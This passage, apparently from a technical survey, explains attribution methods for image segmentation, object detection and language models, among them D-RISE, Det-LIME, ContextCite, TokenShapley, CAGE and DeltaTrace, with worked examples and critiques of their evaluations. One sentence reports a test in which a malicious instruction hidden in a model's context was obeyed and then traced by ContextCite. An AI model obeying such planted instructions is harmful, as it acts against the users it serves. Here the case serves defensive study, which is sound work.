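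They also applied the method to Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs. When the network labelled riders correctly, 22% of the context score fell on bicycles and 11% on buildings. When it mistook riders for pedestrians, 10% fell on bicycles and 24% on buildings. For pedestrians it mistook for riders, 18% fell on bicycles, compared with 3% for pedestrians it labelled correctly. These percentages are consistent with the network using bicycles to recognise riders, but they can't show on their own that a bicycle caused any particular error. A more direct test used a photograph of a cow on a road, which the network had labelled as a horse. It labelled the cow correctly once the surroundings were removed.

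### Faster heatmaps for a region

Grid saliency runs a separate optimisation for each region, with 80 steps on the Cityscapes images. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping (Student Abstract)*, proposed Seg-Grad-CAM, which takes less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. It replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with the sum of the class's scores over the chosen pixels. *Gastro-Intestinal Tract Segmentation Using an Explainable 3D Unet* (2023) describes a Cityscapes example in which the heatmap for "sky" highlighted trees. Vinogradova and colleagues called their results initial and left quantitative tests for later.

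Seg-Grad-CAM, like Grad-CAM, gives each feature map a single weight, which discards information about where the derivatives were large. This matters little when explaining a whole image but a good deal when explaining a small region. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 5 in both the top-left and bottom-right corners, and the region to explain is at the bottom right. The derivative is 0 at the top left and 0.4 at the bottom right. The weight is the average of the two, 0.2, so both corners score 5 × 0.2 = 1.

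In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023) instead multiply each activation by the derivative at its own location, which gives scores of 0 and 2. They can also average the derivatives over small windows, as a compromise between the two methods. Their evidence is a visual comparison on a few photographs and medical scans, where the new heatmaps agreed better with those of RISE, the random-masking method. They acknowledge that the network often can't reproduce its prediction from the highlighted area alone because the area is too small.

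### Testing inside and outside the region

Most researchers have judged segmentation heatmaps by eye. A 2026 benchmark uses a deletion test to measure how much the prediction drops within the target region and how much it changes elsewhere, known as leakage. A heatmap for one car should pick out pixels that affect that car, so large changes to the rest of the scene count against it. The benchmark covers three pretrained networks and two photograph collections, Pascal VOC and SBD. It also tests how much each heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

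In these results, the kinds of method that do better on deletion, a measure of faithfulness, tend to be less stable. Stability alone is weak evidence of quality, since a heatmap that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable. The benchmark also introduces a method that combines gradients with the measured effect of removing whole regions, giving most weight to places where the two agree. It beat the gradient-only methods on deletion but took longer to run.

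The methods ranked differently on insertion tests. On SBD, the combined method came third of four, with an average insertion gain of 0.11, while the others gained 0.28, 0.23 and 0.10. On Pascal VOC it came second, with 0.07 against 0.12 for the best. Broad heatmaps tend to do well on insertion because they restore more of the scene, even when they are less selective on the other tests. The spread between runs was large, at about 0.20 for the two best methods on SBD.

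Averages over networks can mislead as well. One method's leakage on Pascal VOC averaged 0.98 over three networks, but it was about 2.57 on DeepLabV3 and only 0.27 and 0.12 on the other two. Anyone choosing a heatmap method for a segmentation network would do better to test it on that network than to rely on the average.

### Following a box through masked images

The main difficulty in explaining detectors is finding the same object again after altering the image. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* introduced D-RISE, which does this by comparing whole detections.

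The first step is to write the detection to be explained as a target: the corners of its box, an objectness of 1, and a probability of 1 for its class. Objectness is the detector's estimate that a box contains an object of any kind. D-RISE then covers the image with thousands of random masks, as RISE does, and runs the detector on each masked copy. Detectors generate many candidate boxes, called proposals, before they discard the weak and duplicate ones. D-RISE compares every proposal with the target using

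similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Class similarity is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities.

Suppose the target is a dog in a box 10 units wide and 10 high. In one masked image the detector proposes a box of the same size, shifted 2 units sideways. The boxes share 80 square units and together cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. The proposal's probabilities for dog, cat and horse are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their cosine similarity with (1, 0, 0) is

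0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.88

With an objectness of 0.9, the similarity is 0.53. Two other proposals from the same masked image score lower:

| Proposal | Box overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, box shifted sideways | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Cat, almost the same box | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Another dog, elsewhere in the image | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 |

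Because the factors are multiplied, a proposal has to match the target in every respect to score well. D-RISE keeps only the highest similarity, so this mask gets a weight of 0.53. A mask that hid the dog's face might get 0.05. As in RISE, the heatmap is the weighted sum of the masks.

D-RISE can also analyze an object that the detector missed. The user specifies a box and a label for the object, and the same procedure shows which pixels bring the detector's proposals closest to that target. A gradient method has no detection to start from in this case. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, but the D-RISE heatmap highlighted the straps. This suggests that the network had detected useful features but lost the backpack at a later stage, for example when it discarded overlapping boxes. A heatmap that highlighted no relevant region could have meant that the network never learned those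 features.

D-RISE is slow. With 5,000 masks on one graphics processor, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, a fast single-stage detector, and about 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, a slower one. It uses the same masked runs for every object in an image, so explaining ten objects takes hardly longer than explaining one. *EIVE* (2026) offers a much faster method for detectors built on transformers, which reads a separate heatmap for each object from the detector's attention weights during an ordinary run. It can also train the detector to concentrate its attention, which makes the heatmaps more compact but changes the model being explained.

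### Does D-RISE find what the detector uses?

On photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, the brightest point of the D-RISE heatmap fell inside the object's outline 85% of the time, compared with 52% for plain gradients and 42% for Grad-CAM. In YOLOv3, Grad-CAM tends to highlight every object of a similar kind rather than just the one being explained. However, the brightest-point test assumes that the detector uses only the object, so it penalises a heatmap that correctly shows reliance on the surroundings.

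The deletion and insertion tests avoid that assumption. D-RISE scored clearly better than gradients on insertion (0.56 against 0.46) but only slightly better on deletion (0.044 against 0.046, where lower is better). Both tests measured change with D-RISE's own similarity score, while the gradient methods explained only a class probability, so the comparison favoured D-RISE.

The strongest evidence comes from a bias the experimenters planted. They put a blue dot at the top-left corner of every box containing a fire hydrant and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE heatmap highlighted the dot. Averaging the heatmaps for all detected hydrants also produced a bright spot in the top-left corner, so someone who didn't know about the dots could have noticed the problem.

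Interest in such methods has grown quickly. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, searched for articles that mention both "Explainable AI" and "Object Detection" and found 1,070 from 2022 and 3,680 from 2024. Many of these probably mention the terms only in passing, and Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad still describe research on explaining detectors as limited. They group the methods into those that use masking, gradients, backpropagation or graphs.

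### Many animals in one picture

Drone photographs of seals or penguins can contain dozens of animals close together, and a biologist may want to check all the detections at once. *Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026) adapts LIME, an older masking method, for this purpose. LIME divides an image into small patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of patches, and fits a linear model that predicts the original model's output based on which patches are visible. Each patch's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

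In each masked image, Det-LIME looks for a box that overlaps sufficiently with each original animal's box and has the same class. The match earns

min(confidence, 0.95) × (0.7 + 0.3 × overlap)

and an animal with no match earns nothing. A box with a confidence of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.8 earns 0.95 × 0.94, or about 0.89. The cap stops a very confident detection from dominating. Det-LIME then adds up the results for all the animals, either equally or weighted by confidence or size, and fits the linear model to this total.

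Each patch therefore gets one coefficient for the whole group. If hiding a piece of ice makes one seal harder to detect and another easier, the effects can cancel, just as they can in the average over a region. A later step separates the animals by multiplying each coefficient by the share of the patch that lies inside an animal's box and by a weight that falls with distance from the centre of the box.

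The centring step makes the reported accuracy hard to interpret, because a method that favours pixels near the centre of a predicted box will usually put its brightest point inside the true box, whatever the detector relies on. On 75 seals for which a fair comparison was possible, the brightest point fell inside the true box 96% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier version of LIME. On 279 penguins, the figures were 99% and 36%. The share of highlighted pixels inside the box was also higher for seals, at 52% compared with 37%, but for penguins it was 40% for both methods. Zhou and colleagues tested only the complete procedure, so the contribution of the centring step is unknown.

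Det-LIME can still help diagnose mistakes. When the detector mistook a piece of black ice for a seal, the heatmap concentrated on dark, high-contrast texture inside the box, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more pictures of ice and rock to the training data. Det-LIME is less suited to detecting when a model relies on distant surroundings, because a patch entirely outside an animal's box contributes nothing to that animal's part of the heatmap.

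### From where to what

Even an accurate heatmap may tell the user little. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that heatmaps for segmentation and detection models often resemble the predicted mask or box, which the user already has. Their method, L-CRP, separates the heatmap into concepts, treating each channel (feature map) of a convolutional layer as one concept.

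L-CRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. For a segmentation, it gives a relevance of 1 to every pixel that the model assigned to the chosen class and passes this relevance backwards through the network. For a detection, it starts from the class score of the chosen box, so it explains the label but not the position, whereas D-RISE explains both. At the layer of interest, L-CRP adds up the relevance in each channel to measure how much that channel mattered. To find where a channel's evidence lies in the image, it sets the relevance of all the other channels to zero and continues backwards. Example images in which the channel received the most relevance help people guess what it responds to.

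Dreyer and colleagues tested the ranking of channels by switching them off in order, most relevant first. In all four models they tried, this reduced the prediction more than switching off the most active channels first. A channel can be active because of something else in the picture, such as the rider when the horse is being explained. But in one segmentation network, DeepLabV3+, the simpler method of plain gradients ranked the channels better than any version of relevance propagation.

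To look for reliance on background, they calculate a context score, the share of a channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object. If 6 units of relevance fall outside a surfboard's box and 4 inside, the score is 0.6. They checked the scores by replacing the background with noise or flat colours and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between the scores and these changes ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across the four models. The scores have to be calculated separately for each class, because a channel that responds to wave texture may pick up the water around a boat, which is background, or a bird's feathers or the blanket on a bed, which are part of the object.

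In YOLOv6, a more recent single-stage detector, the channels that supported "frisbee" included some that responded to dogs. When Dreyer and colleagues painted a dog out of one photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels had a much smaller effect on average, lowering the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and hardly at all in pictures without one.

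The detector also relied on people to find surfboards more than on surfboards to find people, probably because 97% of the surfboards in the training data appear with a person but only 5% of the people appear with a surfboard. In some photographs, switching off just three background channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

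## What is being explained when a model writes text?

A language model that translates "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est noir" one token at a time. When it predicts "noir", its input contains the English sentence and the words it has already written, "Le chien est". Those French words make an adjective likely to come next, and "black" determines which one. Each generated token is an output that then becomes an input for predicting later tokens, so the question of which inputs mattered for "noir" has more than one correct answer.

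Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses this translation to separate three questions:

| Question | Output to explain | Words that can receive a score |
|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | The prompt only |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt only |

In Nguyen's illustration, most of the score falls on "Le chien est" for the local question and on "black" for the prompt-conditioned question. The prompt-conditioned calculation still includes the French words, but the attribution method holds them fixed while it varies the prompt. Answering the span-level question means adding up the prompt's direct effect on each French word. CAGE, a method from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), also follows effects that pass through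 words already written.

### Five choices behind every score

Nguyen calls a full statement of such a question an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the score, which is the number to explain, such as a log-probability
- the conditioning, meaning whatever stays fixed during the calculation
- the output, which may be one word or a whole passage
- the process that generates the output, such as writing from left to right
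- the eligible features, meaning the parts of the input that can receive credit

The score is the explanation target. The other four are usually obvious for an image classifier but not for text, and Nguyen notes that attribution methods often leave them unstated.

Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document. An engineer runs an attribution method on the invented word, finds most of the score on the preceding words of the summary, and concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The heatmap explains only the choice of that word given the text before it, and it could look the same if a confusing sentence in the document had caused the error. To find out whether the document played a part, the engineer has to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document's words.

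Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words receive, using OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For answers of at most 16 tokens, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to the logit of each generated token (its raw output, before conversion to a probability). Under the local contract, the model's own words received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the beginning-of-text token, which tends to receive a high score despite carrying no content. Answers this short contain few generated words, so the share for the model's own words could well be larger in an essay.

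Holding the generated words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.63, and the two top-five lists shared only 56% of their tokens on average. Removing the generated words from a local heatmap therefore doesn't produce the prompt-conditioned one. In the local setting, Integrated Gradients interpolates the generated words from the baseline along with the prompt. In the prompt-conditioned setting, it holds them fixed, so it integrates gradients along a different path.

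### When completeness fails

In the expert layers of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The router's selection can change abruptly as Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, and derivatives don't capture the resulting jump in the output. If the output is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, its derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so the scores sum to 0 even though the output rose by 1.

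Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. When the router chose experts again at every step, the median gap over 60 questions was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so finer steps did not reliably help. Reusing the experts chosen for the real input reduced the gap to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. However, those scores describe a network whose selection of experts is fixed, and a word may have part of its effect by changing that selection.

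The rankings were still useful. Deleting tokens in order of their scores did better than a random order for 91% of the generated tokens, and inserting them in that order did so for 78%. Larger gaps were only weakly correlated with worse results on these tests (−0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random order is a low bar, but rejecting these heatmaps for lacking completeness would have discarded information about what the model used.

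### Which number can stand for a text?

The simplest target is the logit of a single token, but a prompt word that raised the logits of all tokens equally would get a high score without changing any probability. The log-probability avoids this problem because it depends on how the token's logit compares with all the others. In Nguyen's experiment, the rankings for the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57.

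Log-probability and probability agreed even less, at 0.47, although one always rises with the other. At any single input, the derivative of the probability p is p times the derivative of log p, so plain gradients would rank the words identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives from many points, and using probability gives more weight to the points where the token is likely.

For a whole answer y to a prompt x, the usual target is the sequence log-probability:

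log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses this target to compare the prompt words that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation of that answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense questions, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. The explanations thus seem to draw on partly different words from the answers, but the measured difference depends heavily on the attribution method. Training a model to improve agreement under one method did not improve it under the other.

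The sequence log-probability scores only the text that the model produced. Suppose the model answers "The meeting is on Tuesday", but would write "It's on Tuesday" if a certain sentence were removed from the prompt. Removing the sentence sharply lowers the probability of the original answer, so the sentence gets credit even though it affected only the wording. This target can also understate a source's importance. If an answer mentions a name from a document three times, the model can copy the second and third mentions from its own text, so only the first depends heavily on the document.

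A contrast between two candidate tokens gives a narrower question. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) consider the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continues with "barking". Ordinary heatmaps usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "from" fits "crying" and "walking" just as well. Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference

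q(barking | x) − q(crying | x)

where q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. The alternative word is called the foil. If "from" adds 4 to both logits, its contrastive score is 0. If "dog" adds 3 to "barking" and 1 to "crying", it scores 2. In their example, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours it over "walking".

Ten graduate students tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, in a test of whether contrastive explanations help people. Across 4,000 trials, their accuracy was 61.4% with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient heatmap and 65.6% with a contrastive one. The gain is small, even though choosing between two words is the task where contrastive heatmaps should help most. A contrast also hides all evidence that supports both words, and someone has to choose the foil, the word that the prediction is compared with.

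All these targets require probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced MExGen, which can work from text alone. It alters the input, has the model write a new text, and measures how similar that text is to the original output. The measure can be the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, or BERTScore, which compares the representations of their words. These measures can recognise a paraphrase, but they may also rate "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" as highly similar. Nguyen points out that scoring a newly written text measures something different from rescoring the original one.

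To limit the number of model runs, MExGen scores whole sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it this way on three open models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that heatmaps based on log-probability did well under several tests, and they recommend log-probability as the target when probabilities are available. Yet the 88 machine-learning practitioners in their user study judged the BERTScore heatmaps to be more faithful. People can't see what a model depends on, so this result is better evidence of which heatmaps look convincing than of which are faithful.

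### ContextCite

Many systems give a language model a set of retrieved documents along with the user's question. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced context attribution in *ContextCite* as the problem of finding the parts of those documents that led the model to write a given statement. They distinguish this from finding the parts that support the statement. If the model writes something false because it misread a sentence, that sentence led to the statement without supporting it.

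ContextCite works much like LIME, with sentences in place of image patches:

1. Split the documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and compute the probability p that the model would write its original response. Repeat this many times.
3. Convert each probability to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
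4. Fit a linear model to these numbers, as LIME does, and use its weights as the sentences' scores. A penalty called LASSO pushes most of the weights to zero.

Suppose there are two sentences, A and B. The response has a probability of 0.9 with both, 0.5 without A, 0.75 without B and 0.25 without either. The corresponding odds are 9, 1, 3 and ⅓, so removing A always divides the odds by 9, and removing B divides them by 3. These effects add up on the logarithmic scale, so A scores log 9 ≈ 2.20 and B scores log 3 ≈ 1.10, apart from a little shrinkage from the penalty.

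Duplicate sentences are harder to score. If A and B state the same fact, the probability might be 0.9 when either or both are present and 0.1 when neither is. Removing one sentence at a time would then give each a score of 0. A linear fit without the penalty gives each 2.20, which shows that they matter but wrongly predicts that removing only one would lower the probability.

Because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences, the penalty lets the method work with few deletions. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Across two models and three datasets, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat attention weights, gradients, embedding similarity and removing one sentence at a time. These tests favoured ContextCite because they measured how deletions change the probability of the response, which is nearly the quantity it fits. In a more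 independent test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in the context. When the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked the instruction first more than 95% of the time.

### From sentences to tokens

Later methods aim to make context attribution more fine-grained or reduce the computation it requires. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a combination of the model's attention signals to predict the effects of deletions, so that a new response doesn't need its own set of deletions.

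*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens, because one sentence can contain several facts. It stores each token in the context with a vector that represents the words before it. To explain a response token, it finds the stored vectors closest to the vector for the words before that token, then computes Shapley values with the stored tokens as players. In the tested version, a set of players has a value of 1 if its closest member matches the response token, and 0 otherwise.

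Suppose the response contains "1998", and the three closest stored tokens, from nearest to farthest, are "1998", "1997" and "1998". Their scores are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The score for "1997" is negative because that token blocks the farther "1998" whenever the nearer one is absent.

These are exact Shapley values for the nearest-neighbour rule, not for the language model. TokenShapley deletes nothing from the language model's input, so its scores don't measure what the model would have written if part of that input were missing. A paraphrase can never get a positive score, because the tokens must match exactly. TokenShapley is therefore closer to a search for supporting text, and the results fit that reading. With Llama-3, it picked the right passage for marked words 92.5% of the time on the QuoteSum dataset, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. On Natural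 Questions, where the correct source is the passage containing the answer, it scored about the same as ContextCite (F1 scores of 0.417 and 0.412). On news summaries, Xiao and colleagues deleted the sentences each method chose and measured the fall in the summary's log-probability. ContextCite with 64 deletions did better on this test, with a fall of 1.38 compared with 1.01 for TokenShapley.

HETA, from Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, goes back to the inside of the model. The score of token i for the next token is

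Mᵢ × (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is token i's share of the attention flow that ends at the position of the predicted token. Sᵢ measures the curvature of the log-probability, using second derivatives. Iᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much masking token i changes the next-token probabilities. None of the three can be negative, so HETA can't show that a token made the prediction less likely.

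Pramanik and colleagues include curvature because a slope can be zero where a function still bends, as x² does at 0. But their example, log(1 + eᶻ) at very negative z, doesn't support this argument. At z = −10 the slope and the curvature are both about 0.000045, so adding second derivatives doesn't recover the influence that first derivatives miss. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) capture interactions without requiring second derivatives, by measuring how one token's presence changes another token's score.

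The masking term has a different problem, which is that it can credit a word for a prediction even when masking the word doesn't change that prediction's probability. For example, if masking a word leaves the predicted token at a probability of 0.5 but changes two other tokens from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.42.

HETA's reported results are much better than those of its competitors. On one test of faithfulness with the model GPT-J, it scored 10.3, while the next best method scored 2.05. That test perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how the output probabilities shift, which resembles HETA's own masking term. Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 paragraphs that join part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. Their metric is the share of the score on the relevant science words minus the share on the story, which can't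 exceed 1 for non-negative scores. They report 4.80 for HETA and 3.60 for the runner-up, so the numbers must be on some other scale. The science passage also comes after the story, just before the question, so a method that favoured recent words would do well. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA takes more time and memory than simpler methods.

### When the fact is already in the weights

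A passage that states exactly the fact in the response can still get an attribution score near zero if the model learned the fact in training and would have written it without the passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four methods, including ContextCite and TokenShapley, by comparing each method's ranking of passages before and after training a model on relevant documents. For Llama-3-8B, the agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical.

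Trinh and colleagues consider this unfaithful, since the passage supports the answer equally well in both cases. But a low score is correct if the question is what led the model to write the statement, which is how Cohen-Wang and colleagues intended ContextCite to behave. In practice, a reader can't tell whether a low-scoring passage is irrelevant or merely redundant. Trinh and colleagues adapted the four methods to separate the two sources of knowledge, but none could do it reliably. Someone who wants evidence for a claim should therefore not discard a passage because of a low score.

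### Diffusion language models

A common type of diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in a variable order rather than left to right, so there is no single next token to explain. In Nguyen's example, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One can ask what shaped a half-finished text, which stage committed the model to "Paris" instead of another capital, or which words of the prompt explain the final answer. To score a stage, the experimenter has to disturb it and run the rest of the process, because hiding a word of the prompt would test that word's influence instead.

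Integrated Gradients worked better on the diffusion model Steerling-8B than on OLMoE. On Steerling-8B, the completeness gap fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256, and it reached 13% with 2,048 steps on a version trained to follow instructions. Nguyen attributes the better results to the fact that the calculation replays the order in which the model filled in the text instead of choosing it again. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

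*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) introduces DLIG, which scores each prompt token at every layer and step. At a chosen layer and step, DLIG compares the network's activations with the prompt present and with the prompt masked, keeping the text generated so far the same. It then applies Integrated Gradients between the two sets of activations. The scores over all positions sum to the difference that the prompt makes. But in deeper layers, the positions of the generated words already contain information from the prompt, so the prompt tokens' own scores can cover only part of its effect.

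Aswal and Hudelot used DLIG to test explanations for why a model answered "Yes" too often when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The average depth was just above layer 7 of 24 for both "Yes" and "No" answers, so they did not appear to draw on different layers. The answers did differ in timing. The model's confidence in "Yes" was high from the first step, while its confidence in "No" was barely above one half.

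In a second task, the model had to follow a chain of facts to choose between two options. When it chose correctly, the facts on the right chain received more of the supporting score than chance would predict. When it chose wrongly, the score was concentrated on the facts that the model cited in its text. But where the cited chain differed from the right one, the two chains received about the same score, so DLIG could not show which chain had led to the wrong answer.

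## How can a prompt's influence be traced through a long chain of reasoning?

One question in MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. It describes the film only as one from 2004 in which Kam Heskin plays Paige Morgan. The accompanying text gives the title, *The Prince and Me*, and the director, Martha Coolidge. A model that reasons in writing might name the film, then the director, then count the letters in "arth" and answer "4". The count requires only the name "Martha", which the model has just written. The sentence about Heskin's role led the model to the film but has almost no direct influence on the "4".

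An attribution method that scores only the prompt's direct influence on the answer will miss that sentence. Summing the direct influences on every word of the response would give the sentence some credit, but just as much to a fact that the model used in a digression and then dropped.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much such a method misses. They had Qwen3-8B retrieve facts scattered through a long text and explained its answers with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the reasoning tokens' share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, 26% of the key prompt tokens scored in the top tenth of all prompt tokens, but under 10% did when it reasoned first, although it answered correctly both times.

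### Multiplying influence along paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, by Walker and Ewetz, introduces CAGE, a method that traces influence back through the written steps. CAGE uses any base attribution method to score how much each earlier token, including those the model generated, influenced each generated token. The scores form a table with one row per generated token. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum.

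Suppose a prompt has two tokens, p₁ and p₂, and the model writes y₁ and then y₂. If the raw scores for y₂ are 0, 0.4 and 1.6, they become 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The whole table might be:

| | p₁ | p₂ | y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| y₂ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each entry is the weight of an arrow from an earlier token to a later one, so the table describes a directed graph. Direct attribution gives p₁ nothing for y₂. But y₂ draws 0.8 of its influence from y₁, which in turn draws 0.9 from p₁ and 0.1 from p₂:

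score of p₁ = 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

score of p₂ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

For longer texts, let A be the table written as a square matrix, with a row of zeros for each prompt token. The entries of A² add up the weights of all two-step paths, those of A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because arrows only point forward in the text. In the example A³ is already zero. The prompt's scores for each generated token sum to 1, since every path leads back to the prompt eventually. To explain several tokens, CAGE adds their rows, and it can explain any part of a response without running the base method again. In their experiments Walker and Ewetz use whole sentences in place of tokens, which keeps the table small.

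### How much does propagation help?

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using five base methods and three datasets. They report an average gain of 40% and a maximum of 134%, but both figures come from one measure on one dataset of arithmetic word problems, with "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the original sentences. The measure, attribution coverage, is the proportion of original sentences that get between half and one and a half times an equal share of the score. In a problem with four original sentences, for example, a sentence counts if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5% of the score.

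CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. However, coverage assumes that the model relies on all the original sentences about equally, so a faithful explanation would score badly if the model relied on only one. The deletion tests avoid that assumption. CAGE outperformed the alternatives in all 120 of those comparisons, though by smaller margins, averaging 16% on the word problems and 11% on the other two datasets.

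### What the graph assumes

Discarding negative scores can hide negative influence. If p₁'s raw score for y₂ had been −0.5 instead of 0, the final table would be the same and p₁ would still get 0.72, even though it directly made y₂ less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend this choice by arguing that multiplying negative numbers along paths makes signs flip and influences cancel.

CAGE's ablation gives only weak support for removing negative values. On 100 MorehopQA questions with sentence masking as the base method, the full version of CAGE had a deletion score of 0.186, where lower is better. The score was 0.212 without the division by row sums, and 0.214 when the negative values were kept as well. So nearly all the benefit came from the division. The ablation did not include a version that keeps the signs but still controls the size of each row.

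The division also makes the preceding text's influence on each generated token total exactly 1, so an answer the model gave from memory would still appear to come entirely from the prompt.

Multiplying the weights also assumes that each step passes on its influences in fixed proportions. Suppose a model writes "Anna has 12 pens", taking the number from one prompt sentence and the word "pens" from another. If the answer depends only on the number, sentence-level CAGE will still credit both prompt sentences.

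Like ContextCite, CAGE treats the written text as fixed. It can therefore show that the written argument relied on the sentence about Heskin's role, but not that the model would have answered differently without that sentence.

### Tracing thousands of tokens

Filling in the table is slow. According to Pan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients can take over ten hours to explain a response of 5,000 tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, saves time by explaining a whole span of tokens at once. In each attention head, an earlier token j contributes a vector vⱼ to a later token i, multiplied by an attention weight αᵢⱼ. The contribution to a span S is therefore

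Σ over i in S of αᵢⱼvⱼ = vⱼ × Σ over i in S of αᵢⱼ

and the expensive part, vⱼ, has to be computed only once for each source token. FlashTrace scores each contribution by how much the span's combined vector would shrink without it.

FlashTrace makes a second pass to trace the answer back to the prompt. This pass weights the reasoning tokens by their scores from the first pass and explains the weighted span. In the small example, the first pass gives 0.2 to p₂ and 0.8 to y₁, and the second splits y₁'s 0.8 into 0.72 for p₁ and 0.08 for p₂, which matches CAGE. In a longer chain, some of the score remains on reasoning tokens after the second pass, and FlashTrace leaves it out by default.

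Tracing a 5,000-token span took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest competing method. The shortcut is slightly less accurate than tracing every reasoning token separately: its deletion score on MorehopQA was 0.128, compared with 0.116 (lower is better).

Unlike FlashTrace, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can give negative scores. It runs the model twice on a fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked, and measures the change in the response's log-probability. It then works backwards through the network to divide this change among the tokens. At each operation, it uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the derivative at one point.

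For example, suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original, and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor, so the weight receives 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the value receives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which sum to the true change of 1.0. Using the derivatives in the original run would give 0.8 and 0.6, which sum to 1.4. Since every operation preserves the total, the final scores satisfy completeness.

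On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. When a question asked for eight items at once, it did worse than FlashTrace (0.43 against 0.35). The deletion test suits DeltaTrace because both mask tokens in the same way and measure the log-probability of the same response. In most of these experiments, the target was the entire response, so a fact that influenced only a digression could get credit.

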